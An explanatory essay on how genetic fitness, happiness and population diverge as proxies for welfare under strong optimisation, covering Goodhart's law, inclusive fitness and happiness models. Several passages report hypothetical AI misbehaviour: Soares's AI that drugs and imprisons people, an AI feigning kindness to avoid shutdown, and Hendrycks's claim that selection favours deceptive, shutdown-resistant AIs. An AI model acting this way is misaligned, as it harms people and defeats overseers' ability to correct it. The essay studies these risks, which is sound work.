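# Fitness, happiness or population: how proxy objectives for human welfare come apart under optimisation

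## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Human welfare means how well lives go for the people who live them. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and nobody can measure it directly, so anyone who wants a powerful decision-maker to promote it has to give the decision-maker a more definite goal. That goal is a proxy, a quantity used in place of what matters because it is easier to state, measure or learn. Genetic fitness, long-run happiness and long-run population are proxies that recur in writing on evolution, ethics and artificial intelligence. They tend to favour the same acts in familiar conditions but can favour very different ones in new conditions, and the difference matters more as the decision-maker gains power.

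For example, a band of people might be choosing how to live. We can score each option from 0 to 10 on one lineage's share of the gene pool, average happiness and the number of people. The scores are illustrative.

| Option | Share of gene pool | Average happiness | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forage and store food | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bank copies of one's genes | 10 | 2 | 2 |
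| Bliss for a few | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Crowded settlement | 2 | 1 | 10 |

An objective is the quantity that an agent or process acts to increase. Suppose the band knows only the first three options. Foraging and storing food ranks first in every column, so the band would choose it whichever column was its objective. Someone watching would therefore learn nothing about which objective the band had. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that the available observations could not, even in principle, single out one objective.

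With the last three options added, each column has a different highest-scoring option, and each of these scores only 1 or 2 in the other columns, which is worse than the 3 that storing food gave. So if average happiness is what matters, an agent that maximises population does less damage while it cannot build the settlement. New options can come from a novel environment, one with choices or causal links absent from the setting in which people formed or tested the objective. They can also come from more optimisation pressure, which is how hard the agent searches for a high score. For example, the settlement may have been possible all along, but an agent that stopped after the first three options would never have found it.

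### The candidates

Genetic fitness here means inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes relative to others, counting effects on relatives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, return to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's wording. His definition starts with the number of adult offspring an individual produces, excluding the effects of the particular help or harm its neighbours gave it. It then adds the effects of the individual's own help and harm on its neighbours' reproduction, multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness is one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling, one eighth for a cousin and zero for a stranger. An act that reduces the actor's offspring by *c* and increases a relative's by *b* raises inclusive fitness when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness. For example, giving up one child so that a full sister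 can raise three more is a gain, since half of three is more than one. Excluding the effects of neighbours' help prevents the same child from being counted twice, once for its parent and once for the helper.

Biologists still argue about how to define inclusive fitness. Fromhage and colleagues propose replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the help and harm an individual receives from its social partners. Wild and West reply that the proposal is based on a misreading of Hamilton and that the new quantity does not by itself predict the direction of selection.

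The definition of fitness matters a good deal once somebody maximises it. Hamilton counts adult offspring, so a freezer full of DNA would add nothing to its owner's fitness. Banking copies of DNA scores 10 only if genes count wherever they are. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares considers whether evolution "wanted" many descendants or many copies of the genome, and concludes that the question has no answer because evolution cannot want anything.

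Long-run happiness is ambiguous in a different way, because it can mean either the sum or the average of the happiness of everyone in a future. Doubling the population at the same level of happiness doubles the sum but doesn't change the average. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, takes happiness to be the surplus of pleasure over pain. He assumes that all pleasures and pains can be measured, at least roughly, on one scale, and says that a greatest sum makes no mathematical sense without that assumption. He also holds that when a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness, which makes the objective long-run.

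Sidgwick saw that if extra people would be happy on the whole but would lower average happiness, someone who wants to maximise total happiness has to weigh the extra people's gain against everyone else's loss. That person should favour population growth up to the point where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is largest. He thought that political economists in the tradition of Malthus had often assumed that the average should be maximised.

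The table illustrates this if we treat its scores as real quantities, with zero happiness as the point where pleasure and pain cancel. Multiplying population by average happiness gives 1 × 10 = 10 for bliss for a few, 10 × 1 = 10 for the crowded settlement, and 3 × 3 = 9 for storing food. An agent that maximises the sum is indifferent between the first two, although they are very different futures, and ranks storing food just below them. An agent that maximises the average chooses bliss for a few. The total view in ethics also uses a sum. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives, though welfare may or may not be the same thing as pleasure.

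Long-run population is the number of people, or of life-years, over the whole future. These two counts can rank populations differently. A hundred people who live forty years each and fifty people who live eighty years each both total 4,000 life-years, but the first group has twice as many people. Neither count measures how well those lives go. The argument for using one anyway goes back at least to Sidgwick. If the average life has more pleasure than pain, and growth does not lower that average, then more people means more total happiness.

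### Pursuing, rewarding and choosing an objective

People arguing about these candidate objectives often confuse three questions: what an agent actually pursues, what an objective rewards at its extreme, and what objective anyone should give an optimiser. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

What an agent pursues is a fact about how the agent works. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, separate what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. Their example is a bottle cap, which its designer optimised to keep water in but which doesn't optimise for anything itself. The two are easy to confuse in biology. *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes a tradition of theorists who take inclusive fitness to be the "design objective" of social adaptation, the goal towards which all such adaptation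 is directed. That is a claim about how natural selection shapes organisms, and it doesn't imply that any organism has fitness as its own goal. To test whether people have that goal, Soares asks readers if they would accept being killed and replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread their genes as hard as possible. A true fitness maximiser would accept. Introspection is weak evidence for most claims about the mind, but it seems good enough here, because it only has to show that people care about things other than their genes.

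The outcome an objective ranks highest, out of everything that could possibly happen, is the same whether or not anyone pursues that objective. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, considers what several moral systems would rank highest. They all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. At the extreme, though, utilitarianism ends with a universe full of drugged rats, while a religious morality ends with people singing hymns for ever inside giant gemstone cubes. He compares this to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map. This comparison fits better than his title, which refers to strongly correlated measures disagreeing about who is best. In those cases the winner on one measure usually still does well on the other,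 but the drugged rats are an abomination from the religious point of view.

Which objective to give an optimiser is a practical and moral question whose answer depends on how powerful the optimiser is and whether anyone can correct it later. Someone could believe that only happiness has value and still refuse to make it a powerful machine's goal, because any version that people manage to write down will be slightly wrong. The fact that people do not pursue genetic fitness also leaves open whether they should. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares explicitly advises against giving AI systems happiness as a goal. He wants a much narrower task in the near term and, in the long run, something closer to "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

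### Goodhart's law

The problem in the table is generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. People now use the name for the tendency of any measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and splits this tendency into four mechanisms.

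In the regressional mechanism, the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus random error, so choosing a high *M* selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky error. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, then on average half of any score is error, and an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Measures of national happiness look a bit like this. In Alexander's summary of the research, Scandinavian countries lead when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, and African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives. The top country on one measure will therefore usually not be the top country on another.

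This kind of noise is the mildest of the four problems. Garrabrant points out that the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and Demski and Garrabrant add in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that Bayesian reasoning can correct the inflated estimate. The happiness example may be worse than noise, though. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, a reply to Alexander, contends that positive emotion and meaning conflict across the whole range, because the most meaningful lives are long struggles against adversity. If so, positive emotion was a bad proxy for meaning from the start, and optimising it less aggressively would not help.

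Extremal failure happens when the search reaches places where the old correlation no longer holds. Human ancestors evolved a taste for sugar when sweet food was scarce and correlated with nutrition and survival, and people who can now buy unlimited sugar eat enough to make themselves ill. In Garrabrant's geometrical model, *x* and *y* tend to rise together, but every point must lie within a distance *R* of the centre. If you sample a few points and keep the one with the highest *x*, its *y* will probably be high too. If you sample enough of them, the point you keep will be near (*R*, 0), where *x* is as large as it can be and *y* is only average, because the outcome now depends on the boundary rather than the correlation. The table at the start is an extreme case, since its columns match perfectly over the first three rows and diverge over the rest. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference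 between noise and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and they consider extremal failure harder to foresee because the change comes suddenly as a system scales up.

In the causal case, the measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Garrabrant gives the example that healthy people seldom get bad news from doctors, so someone might stop seeing doctors to avoid bad news, which would not make them any healthier. He admits that he does not know whether this is why people really avoid doctors. He says the case can be recognised because people selected for having received no bad news would still be healthier than average, and the measure fails only when someone intervenes to stop the news. Machine learning has its own version, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates with answer length. If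 informative answers happen to be long, a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length, and a system that optimises the score will then pad its answers.

In adversarial failure, a measure fails because people or other agents with their own goals know it is the target. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly legendary) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, suppose a ministry funds districts according to how happy their residents say they are. Local officials then have a reason to coach respondents or keep the most miserable people out of the survey.

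*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category covers too much to be useful and that "regressional" does not feel like anything the original law was about. The second objection seems right, because with pure noise of the kind in the example, the relation between score and goal is the same at the top of the range as in the middle, so nothing collapses. The optimiser only has to expect less than the score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether pushing further on a proxy is merely useless or actively harmful depends on how often very large errors occur.

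### Two ways for an AI to go wrong about happiness

Goodhart's law concerns the gap between a goal and a measure. A machine that learns its objective from training can add a second gap, because it may learn a different objective from the one its makers intended. Soares imagines an AI trained to make people happy. During training it tells jokes, buys flowers and listens when someone needs to talk. Later it becomes far more capable, and it locks each person in a well-defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The AI was pursuing a concept of happiness all along, but during training it was too weak to bring about the cases where that concept differs from the human one.

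He then describes an AI that behaves identically in training but never pursued happiness at all. It had other drives, such as for energy and memory, in a balance that happened to produce jokes and flowers. Greater capability upsets that balance, and the AI uses most of the universe for things that involve hardly any happiness. Fixing the opiate case means making the AI's concept match the human concept even at the extremes, while fixing the mixture means getting the AI to care about one particular concept in the first place. Soares allows for other possibilities, such as an AI that wants something else entirely and acts kindly because it expects its makers to shut it down otherwise.

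An objective can be badly stated or wrongly learned. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between what programmers intend and the objective they train on the outer alignment problem, and the gap between that training objective and the one the system ends up pursuing the inner alignment problem. They illustrate wrong learning with a maze in which every door is red. The programmers want the agent to reach doors and reward it for doing so, but "reach something red" earns the same reward as "reach a door" in every training maze. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate competently to the red objects. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended objective. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun kept running to the right even after the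 coin had been moved elsewhere.

The opiate AI and the mixture correspond only loosely to a badly stated objective and a wrongly learned one, respectively, though one commenter on Soares's post matches them this way. If the makers had rewarded a reading of pleasure in the brain, the objective they stated would have caused the opiate problem. If they had rewarded real happiness, but only ever in situations involving jokes and flowers, the AI could have learned the opiate concept by itself. Another commenter thinks the two stories differ only in degree, since the AI has the wrong goal in both, and whether that goal counts as one clean goal or a bundle depends on how one describes it. That objection has some force, but fixing the AI would still take different work in each story.

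Soares mainly worries that people will expect the problem to go away as AI gets smarter, because a clever enough system will know what "happy" means. He agrees that it will know, and says GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people should not count. But a system can understand a concept and still pursue something else, as humans do with genetic fitness. An evolutionary biologist can understand inclusive fitness and still use contraception. Soares argues that the idea of fitness never guided primates' behaviour, so condoms did not cause them to misapply it. Hubinger and colleagues also compare evolution to training, though they present the comparison as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny.

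## Genetic fitness as the objective

Genetic fitness could be a good objective to give an optimiser even if people do not pursue it themselves. It has some appeal as a proxy for human welfare because biologists can define it without first deciding what makes a life go well, and because every person alive descends from an unbroken line of ancestors who reproduced. Judging it requires recognising that natural selection increases a gene's share of the population rather than the number of individuals.

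### Share and head count

Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, follows from counting copies of a gene. Suppose a gene makes its carriers help their relatives, so that a carrier has *c* fewer offspring and the relative has *b* more. The relative's extra offspring make up for the carrier's lost ones only to the extent that the relative also carries the gene. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the relative is to carry it than a random member of the population, so the gene gains in proportion to *rb* and loses in proportion to *c*. If *r* is zero, no benefit to the recipient can make up for the lost offspring. Adopting a stranger's child is therefore a loss by this standard, however much the child gains.

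The rule shows which genes become more common relative to others, but this can happen in a population of any size. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that if selection always improved fitness, and fitness meant population growth, then sharks must have multiplied very slowly in the Triassic, which nobody believes. She imagines an ancestral strain competing with a descendant that is 70% fitter, each starting with a million individuals. The ancestor might double to 2 million while the descendant grows to 3.4 million. Or the total might stay fixed at 2 million, with the ancestor falling to 740,740 and the descendant rising to 1,259,260. Either way, the descendant ends up with 63% of the population. In the fixed population, once the ancestor has died out, each of the fitter individuals only replaces itself.

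Kokko describes a long-running experiment on the bacterium *E. coli* in which the evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two compete in one flask, but produce fewer cells than the ancestors when each strain grows alone.

Selection can even favour a gene that shrinks the population. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 left by others, but also harm everyone equally, for example by fouling the water. If *p* is the gene's frequency, this harm multiplies everyone's number of offspring by (1 − 0.2*p*).

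| Gene's frequency | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Growth factor of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The shared damage reduces everyone's offspring by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect how fast the gene spreads. The gene's frequency in the next generation is 1.1*p*/(1 + 0.1*p*), which is higher than *p* until everyone has the gene. Starting from 1%, it reaches half the population in about 48 generations and 99% in about 96. As it spreads, the population's growth factor, (1 + 0.1*p*)(1 − 0.2*p*), falls from 1.0 to 0.88. A population of a million that shrinks at that final rate dies out in about 108 generations. Lacking the gene is no protection, since a non-carrier at the end would leave 0.80 offspring instead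 of 0.88.

The example also distinguishes two possible meanings of "spreading one's genes": increasing the number of copies of a gene and increasing its share of the gene pool. Once the gene's frequency passes about 45%, even carriers no longer replace themselves, so the number of copies falls while the gene's share keeps rising.

The biologist R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" is compatible with this result because, as Kokko explains, it covers only part of the change in a population's average fitness. People often take it to mean that selection improves that average. In the example, the new type outperforms the old one by 0.10 in the old environment, and Fisher's theorem is about this gain. But by the time the new type has taken over, it has changed the environment, and its output has fallen from 1.10 to 0.88. Fisher called this loss of 0.22 environmental deterioration. The net change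 is −0.12.

The example leaves out an effect that often limits the decline in real populations. As numbers fall, the survivors have more food and space, so their output may recover and the population may settle at a smaller size. Even then, the waste can remain. Trees avoid being shaded by other trees by growing tall, which puts energy into trunks that could have gone into seeds, but Kokko notes that the forest as a whole gets hardly any closer to the sun.

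### Evolutionary suicide

When the brake is missing or too weak, biologists speak of evolutionary suicide. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, uses the term for cases where increases in individual fitness drive a species extinct, either directly or by weakening it so much that it dies out by chance. He also lists milder conflicts, in which selection favours a trait that raises the risk of extinction. Large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants are possible examples.

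*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes soil microbes that spend some of their resources on enzymes that break down dead matter into food. Within a single small site, any microbe can eat this food, so a mutant that spends less on enzymes gets just as much and has more resources left for growth. In a large population, selection therefore always reduces spending on enzymes, until there is too little food for the population to survive. In a small population, microbes that spend more on enzymes sometimes take over by chance.

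Selection does not usually end like this. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that compete for places to breed, such as mites attaching to honey bees. In the simplest version, an animal reproduces only if it has a site to itself. Animals that settle anywhere overcrowd the sites, and their numbers can swing chaotically. Selection gradually favours animals that settle only in empty sites, which makes the population stable. In other versions of the model, selection drives the population extinct, but only occasionally.

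According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, evolutionary suicide appears in a wide range of ecological models, but few researchers have looked for it empirically. In one of the paper's scenarios, a predator adapts in a way that opens its habitat to another species, whose arrival then wipes the predator out.

An experiment with an engineered gene directly showed that a gene's share can reach its maximum just as the population collapses. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes a gene in malaria mosquitoes that copies itself into the matching chromosome. An ordinary gene reaches half of a carrier's offspring, but this one reached 96% of the offspring of male carriers and 99% of those of female carriers. Females with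 two copies cannot bite or lay eggs. The researchers put 150 male carriers into each of two cages with 450 ordinary mosquitoes. Every mosquito carried the gene by generation 7 in one cage and generation 11 in the other, and in each cage the next generation produced no eggs. The gene spread by biasing inheritance and not by helping its carriers, so this is not ordinary adaptation.

### What evolved individuals seem to maximise

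Genes that spread could still produce individuals who behave as if they had some sensible goal. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) ask what that goal would be, without claiming that anyone holds it consciously. Their model population lives in patches, each with a fixed number of adults, and some offspring move to other patches. They call a way of behaving uninvadable if any rare mutant that behaves differently eventually dies out. A goal fits evolution if the uninvadable behaviours are exactly those where no individual could better achieve the goal by changing only their own behaviour.

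The textbook version of inclusive fitness, which is one's own fitness plus that of one's neighbours weighted by relatedness, is an obvious candidate for the objective, but it does not work in every case. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with two neighbours whose numbers of offspring depend on what both of them do. When few offspring move away, the uninvadable behaviour may not be the best one for an individual with this goal. With different numbers, mutants can invade the behaviour that such an individual would choose. They also tried averaging an individual's fitness over the possible numbers of neighbours that share its behaviour, which comes closer but can also fail.

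A mutant's success depends on events over many generations. How many of its neighbours are relatives depends on how its ancestors behaved and how well they did. A goal with fixed weights on other individuals' fitness can't account for this, because the right weights change with the behaviour. There are exceptions, such as a population in which all offspring move away, where maximising one's own fitness is enough.

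A simple goal does emerge when selection is weak, meaning that behaviour has only a small effect on survival or reproduction, provided it affects only one of these and doesn't affect migration. Individuals then behave as if they were maximising a mixture of their own material payoff, the payoff they would get if everyone in the group acted as they do, and their advantage over their neighbours. Lehmann and colleagues call these selfishness, Kantian morality and rivalry. For a patch of two, the weights are (1 − *λ*)(1 − *r*), (1 − *λ*)*r* and *λ*(1 − *r*), where *λ* is how strongly neighbours compete for the same breeding places.

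Suppose half the offspring leave their patch in the version of the model where one adult per patch dies at a time and behaviour affects the number of offspring. Then *r* is one third and *λ* is one seventh, so the weights are about 0.57 for selfishness, 0.29 for morality and 0.10 for rivalry. Now suppose one neighbour helps the other, so that the helper has fewer offspring and the other has more. Hamilton's rule with *r* = 1/3 suggests that the benefit must be more than three times the cost. With these weights it must be more than five times the cost, because the extra offspring compete with the helper's own for places to live. Hamilton's rule still works if *b* and *c* already take that competition into account.

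This result weakens one of the main attractions of fitness as an objective, its apparent precision. Biologists can state the conditions under which a gene spreads in a given model, but those conditions don't amount to a goal that an individual could pursue. The three-part goal is also no guide to welfare, because it includes a wish to do better than one's neighbours, and "material payoff" means only whatever leads to more offspring or longer survival.

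### Adaptive success as a guide

Nobody seems to have seriously proposed that a powerful optimiser should maximise literal genetic fitness, but people do defend adaptive success as a guide to which customs and values to keep. Econlib's *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists* quotes the evolutionary biologists Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein as saying "Extinction is failure. Persistence is success". They treat how long someone's descendants persist as a good proxy for fitness, and they say we should presume that any tradition that takes substantial resources and has lasted thousands of years is adaptive.

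This argument has some merit. A tradition that heavily burdened its followers and gave them nothing in return would have put them at a disadvantage against people without it. Using persistence as the measure also avoids the problem in the worked example, where selection favoured the gene in every generation and it still failed to last. But a burdensome trait can persist because it helps individuals compete within a group, without benefiting the group as a whole. Stags with bigger antlers win more mates, yet a population of stags with small antlers would father just as many fawns without the burden of growing large ones.

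The economist Robin Hanson has a more developed argument, which concerns culture. In the passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he describes humanity's "superpower" as natural selection working on behaviours that people copy from each other. This keeps working only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes inside the culture. Otherwise, he writes, "culture should drift into maladaption". Hanson is fairly relaxed about technology and business methods, which many firms try out and compete over. He worries about the values that a whole civilisation shares, because few really separate cultures remain and weak ones seldom die out.

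He also thinks values are hard to copy accurately. As he explains in *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, people learn them by watching what others do and guessing the principle behind it, and everyone guesses a little differently. The errors might cancel out if each person learned from many independent examples. But people often learn from the same few films, songs and historical events, so a whole culture can go wrong in the same direction. He doesn't think we should trust our own approval of recent changes either. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes in values usually come at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be pleased. The best-known symptom of drift he cites is falling fertility.

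One participant in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that this is not really an outside view of our culture, because we only mind losing the culture if we already value what it preserves. Many people in 1500, for instance, would have been horrified by women voting and might well have called it decay. Hanson can correctly reply that a change is not maladaptive just because earlier generations would have hated it, but then he needs to explain why anyone should care whether a change is adaptive.

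The most convincing answer is that a culture that dies out can no longer promote anything it values. That is a good reason to keep adaptive success above some minimum, but not to maximise it. People who want their way of life to last need to replace themselves over the long run, but they don't need to give up everything else they care about to grow faster. So even if Hanson is right about the facts, his argument supports treating survival as a constraint.

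Others look to evolution for a method instead of a goal. Genes have no understanding of the world, but they build brains that mostly act in ways that spread them, so perhaps AI developers could copy the process that produced those brains. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures whose environment contained food, obstacles and predators but no reward signal. Each creature inherited one neural network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation. During its life it learned to act in ways that raised the rating. A creature that inherited a bad rating network could learn to run at predators. Over many generations, selection left creatures with better rating networks, and learning then became useful.

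Animal brains seem to rely on many specific drives, such as hunger, fear and attraction, rather than a general wish for fitness. This may be because an animal gets little reliable information about how many descendants it will have, and gets it far too late to learn from. A single general goal might also be easier for other animals to exploit. If this is right, evolution is a poor argument for giving a machine a single objective, including fitness. Copying evolution is also worrying because it works by letting enormous numbers of unsuccessful organisms die. How well it worked in humans is disputed.

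### What a literal fitness maximiser would build

How humans evolved does not establish what they should aim at. A gene spreads because of its effects on reproduction, but that does not make its spread good. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, which does nothing to justify it. A defender of evolutionary ethics has to add a premise, such as that survival is good, and then defend it.

If fitness is measured as a lineage's share of the population, a capable machine with fitness as its goal could raise it by killing outsiders as well as by adding members. Suppose the lineage has 10 members in a population of 100. Doubling the lineage raises its share to 20 out of 110, or 18%. Killing 50 outsiders instead raises it to 10 out of 50, or 20%. If the machine kills every outsider, the share reaches 100% and cannot improve, even though only 10 people are left.

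If the machine counted copies instead of shares, it would fill warehouses with DNA. A human cell contains about 6.6 trillionths of a gram of DNA, so one gram holds around 150 billion complete genomes, far more than there are people alive. Under Hamilton's definition, the machine would have to breed adults instead, but they could be barely conscious or constantly miserable. We could keep adding conditions about what sort of adults should count, but then the conditions would describe welfare and fitness would add very little.

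Fitness normally worked through bodies and minds much like ours for as long as nobody could manufacture genomes or redesign the organisms that carry them. A defender of fitness as the objective could appeal to this correlation, but extremal Goodhart applies to it: the correlation holds under ordinary conditions and fails under extreme optimisation.

### When selection is the optimiser

Something like this could happen without anyone choosing fitness as a goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers how competition might affect minds that run as software and can be copied and edited. In one scenario, people hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because the modules are more efficient, and eventually there may be no conscious person left. In another, minds that spend time on anything unproductive lose out to minds that only work.

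Bostrom accepts that humour, art and play may have been useful in our evolution, as displays that were hard to fake and so advertised a person's qualities. But future minds might have more efficient ways of proving what they can do, and the displays would then use up resources without any benefit to fitness. Antlers are a similar kind of display, and stags as a population would be better off without them, but humour, art and play may be a large part of what makes human life worth living.

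This also makes it harder to treat survival as a mere constraint, because keeping a comfortable minimum of adaptive success works only if nobody else is growing as fast as possible and taking the resources. Bostrom concludes that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be global coordination strong enough to change which ways of life succeed. Such coordination would also be dangerous, since whoever controlled it would control everyone's future.

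Dan Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success that depend on the variation. Jablonski notes that things other than organisms can meet these conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems do, because developers build many different systems, reuse the features of those that do well and abandon the rest. Companies and armies that hand over more decisions to AI may also beat more cautious rivals. He expects selection to favour systems that deceive people, gain influence and are hard to switch off, even if no developer wants those traits and no system has the goal of spreading itself.

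The argument depends a lot on who does the selecting. Breeders made dogs friendlier to people than wolves are. Deliberate selection can also undo a wasteful contest. As Kokko notes, breeding shorter crop plants raised yields, although a short plant would lose the competition for light in an open field. Hendrycks himself recommends designing the motives of AI systems carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. But a plant breeder decides which plants reproduce and doesn't compete with them. AI developers are under pressure from each other, and when choosing which systems to keep, they may not be able to tell a cooperative system from one that only appears cooperative.

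## Long-run happiness as the objective

Happiness is a more promising objective than genetic fitness because it is at least part of what makes a life go well for the person living it. A gene can spread through a population while making every member miserable. Hedonists believe that a person's welfare consists entirely of their pleasure and pain, so for them happiness is welfare itself rather than a proxy for it. Even then, anything we use to detect happiness, such as a smile or a survey answer, is still a proxy.

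### The case for happiness

In the 1780s Jeremy Bentham proposed judging every action by its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of the people it affects. *Utility and Happiness* (Kimball and Willis, 2023) quotes a passage in which he treats benefit, advantage, pleasure, good and happiness as the same thing.

The view is most convincing for pain. Someone with a burnt hand doesn't need a theory to know that something bad is happening, and the pain would be just as bad if nobody else knew about it. Other goods seem to need more explanation. Sidgwick argued that knowledge, beauty and virtue would be worthless in a universe without conscious beings. He also thought that when people calmly ask themselves why these things matter, they can justify them only by how they contribute to somebody's happiness. He then asked how we should weigh one good against another if happiness isn't the common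 standard. An optimiser has to answer that question, because it will constantly have to give up some of one good to get more of another.

The claim about what people can justify is the weakest part of this argument. A sincere friend and one who secretly despises you could give you equally pleasant evenings, but most people would prefer the sincere one. Hedonists can reply that we have learnt to value sincerity because insincere friends usually hurt us in the end. Sidgwick also believed that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to miss it, so caring about friendship or truth for its own sake may make someone happier. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) and argue that bias distorts some of the best-known intuitions against hedonism.

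### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Even if hedonism is true, happiness may be hard to raise permanently, because it did not evolve to stay high. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) models happiness as a tool that helps an animal rank its options.

In Rayo and Becker's model, a forager chooses where to look for fruit, and she goes wherever her expected happiness is highest. Her harvest depends partly on this choice and partly on luck. Her happiness has a minimum and a maximum, say 0 and 1, because a brain can produce only so much reward. She cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. Rayo and Becker ask which way of turning harvests into happiness would leave the fewest inferior options she might confuse with the best one. Selection should favour whichever way does this, since foragers who gather more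 tend to leave more descendants.

If happiness had no limits, it could rise so steeply that even a tiny difference in the harvest would feel enormous. Because it has limits, it can rise steeply only over a narrow range, which must be placed where it helps most. The solution is a single step, with happiness equal to 1 if the forager's harvest reaches a reference point and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose one patch yields 10 kg on average and another yields 9 kg, and each harvest varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 kg. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 kg, the patches would give an expected happiness of 0.50 and 0.45. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kg, they would give 0.60 and 0.40. A forager who notices only differences above 0.1 would have to guess in the first case but would choose correctly in the second.

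The step works only if it is in the right place. Suppose a good season adds 10 kg to both patches.

| Season | Reference point | Chance of happiness at the better patch | Chance of happiness at the worse patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5 kg | 60% | 40% |
| Good, old reference point | 9.5 kg | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Good, new reference point | 19.5 kg | 60% | 40% |

If the reference point stays at 9.5 kg, the forager is happy everywhere and cannot tell which patch is better. Moving it to 19.5 kg lets her tell again but removes her extra happiness. Rayo and Becker show that as her sensitivity improves, the best reference point approaches the average harvest from the best choice. A forager who always chooses well is then happy about half the time, however rich her surroundings are, and luck determines when.

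The best reference point uses the information that best predicts the harvest. If conditions drift from day to day, the best predictor is yesterday's harvest, so the forager gets used to any improvement. If the weather affects everyone, the neighbours' average harvest shows how much of her own was due to the weather, so she compares herself with them. When both apply, the reference point is her own last harvest plus the neighbours' average gain. Suppose her harvest rises from 10 kg to 12 kg while her neighbours' average rises from 10 kg to 13 kg. Her reference point is 13 kg, so she is unhappy even though she has more fruit than before. If all the harvests stay the same the next day, her reference point falls to 12 kg and she has got used to having less than her neighbours.

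Suppose a machine has to keep the foragers permanently happy. Giving them more fruit works only until their reference points catch up. Giving them a little more every day works for longer if reference points just follow past harvests. Rayo and Becker suggest that taxes which make incomes rise over a lifetime could increase happiness in this way, but the benefit would vanish if people came to expect the increases. The machine could also exploit the foragers' comparisons with their neighbours by depriving one forager to make the rest happy. If nine foragers get 11 kg and the tenth gets 1 kg, the average is 10 kg and nine of the ten get more than that.

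It might be easier to change the brain directly. Rayo and Becker compare happiness to a voltmeter, which is more precise when calibrated for the problem at hand. A machine that maximises only the reading could fix the needle at the top. The foragers would then be equally happy wherever they went and would have no reason to look for fruit, so the machine would have to feed them.

Permanent happiness need not be this disabling. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed raising the whole range of feeling, so that people would still feel better at some times than others but even their worst moments would be pleasant. This is possible in the model, where a forager whose happiness ran from 10 to 11 would make the same choices as one whose happiness ran from 0 to 1. It may be harder to achieve in real brains, and Rayo and Becker also consider a version of the model in which extreme feelings harm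 the body. In that version, happiness follows an S-shaped curve instead of a step.

The model probably also exaggerates how completely happiness resets. Kimball and Willis divide happiness into elation, a brief response to good or bad news about one's life, and baseline mood, which lasting circumstances can change. If they are right, an optimiser could make people somewhat happier in the long run by improving their circumstances, without altering their brains. However, they think many people don't know what would improve their own baseline mood.

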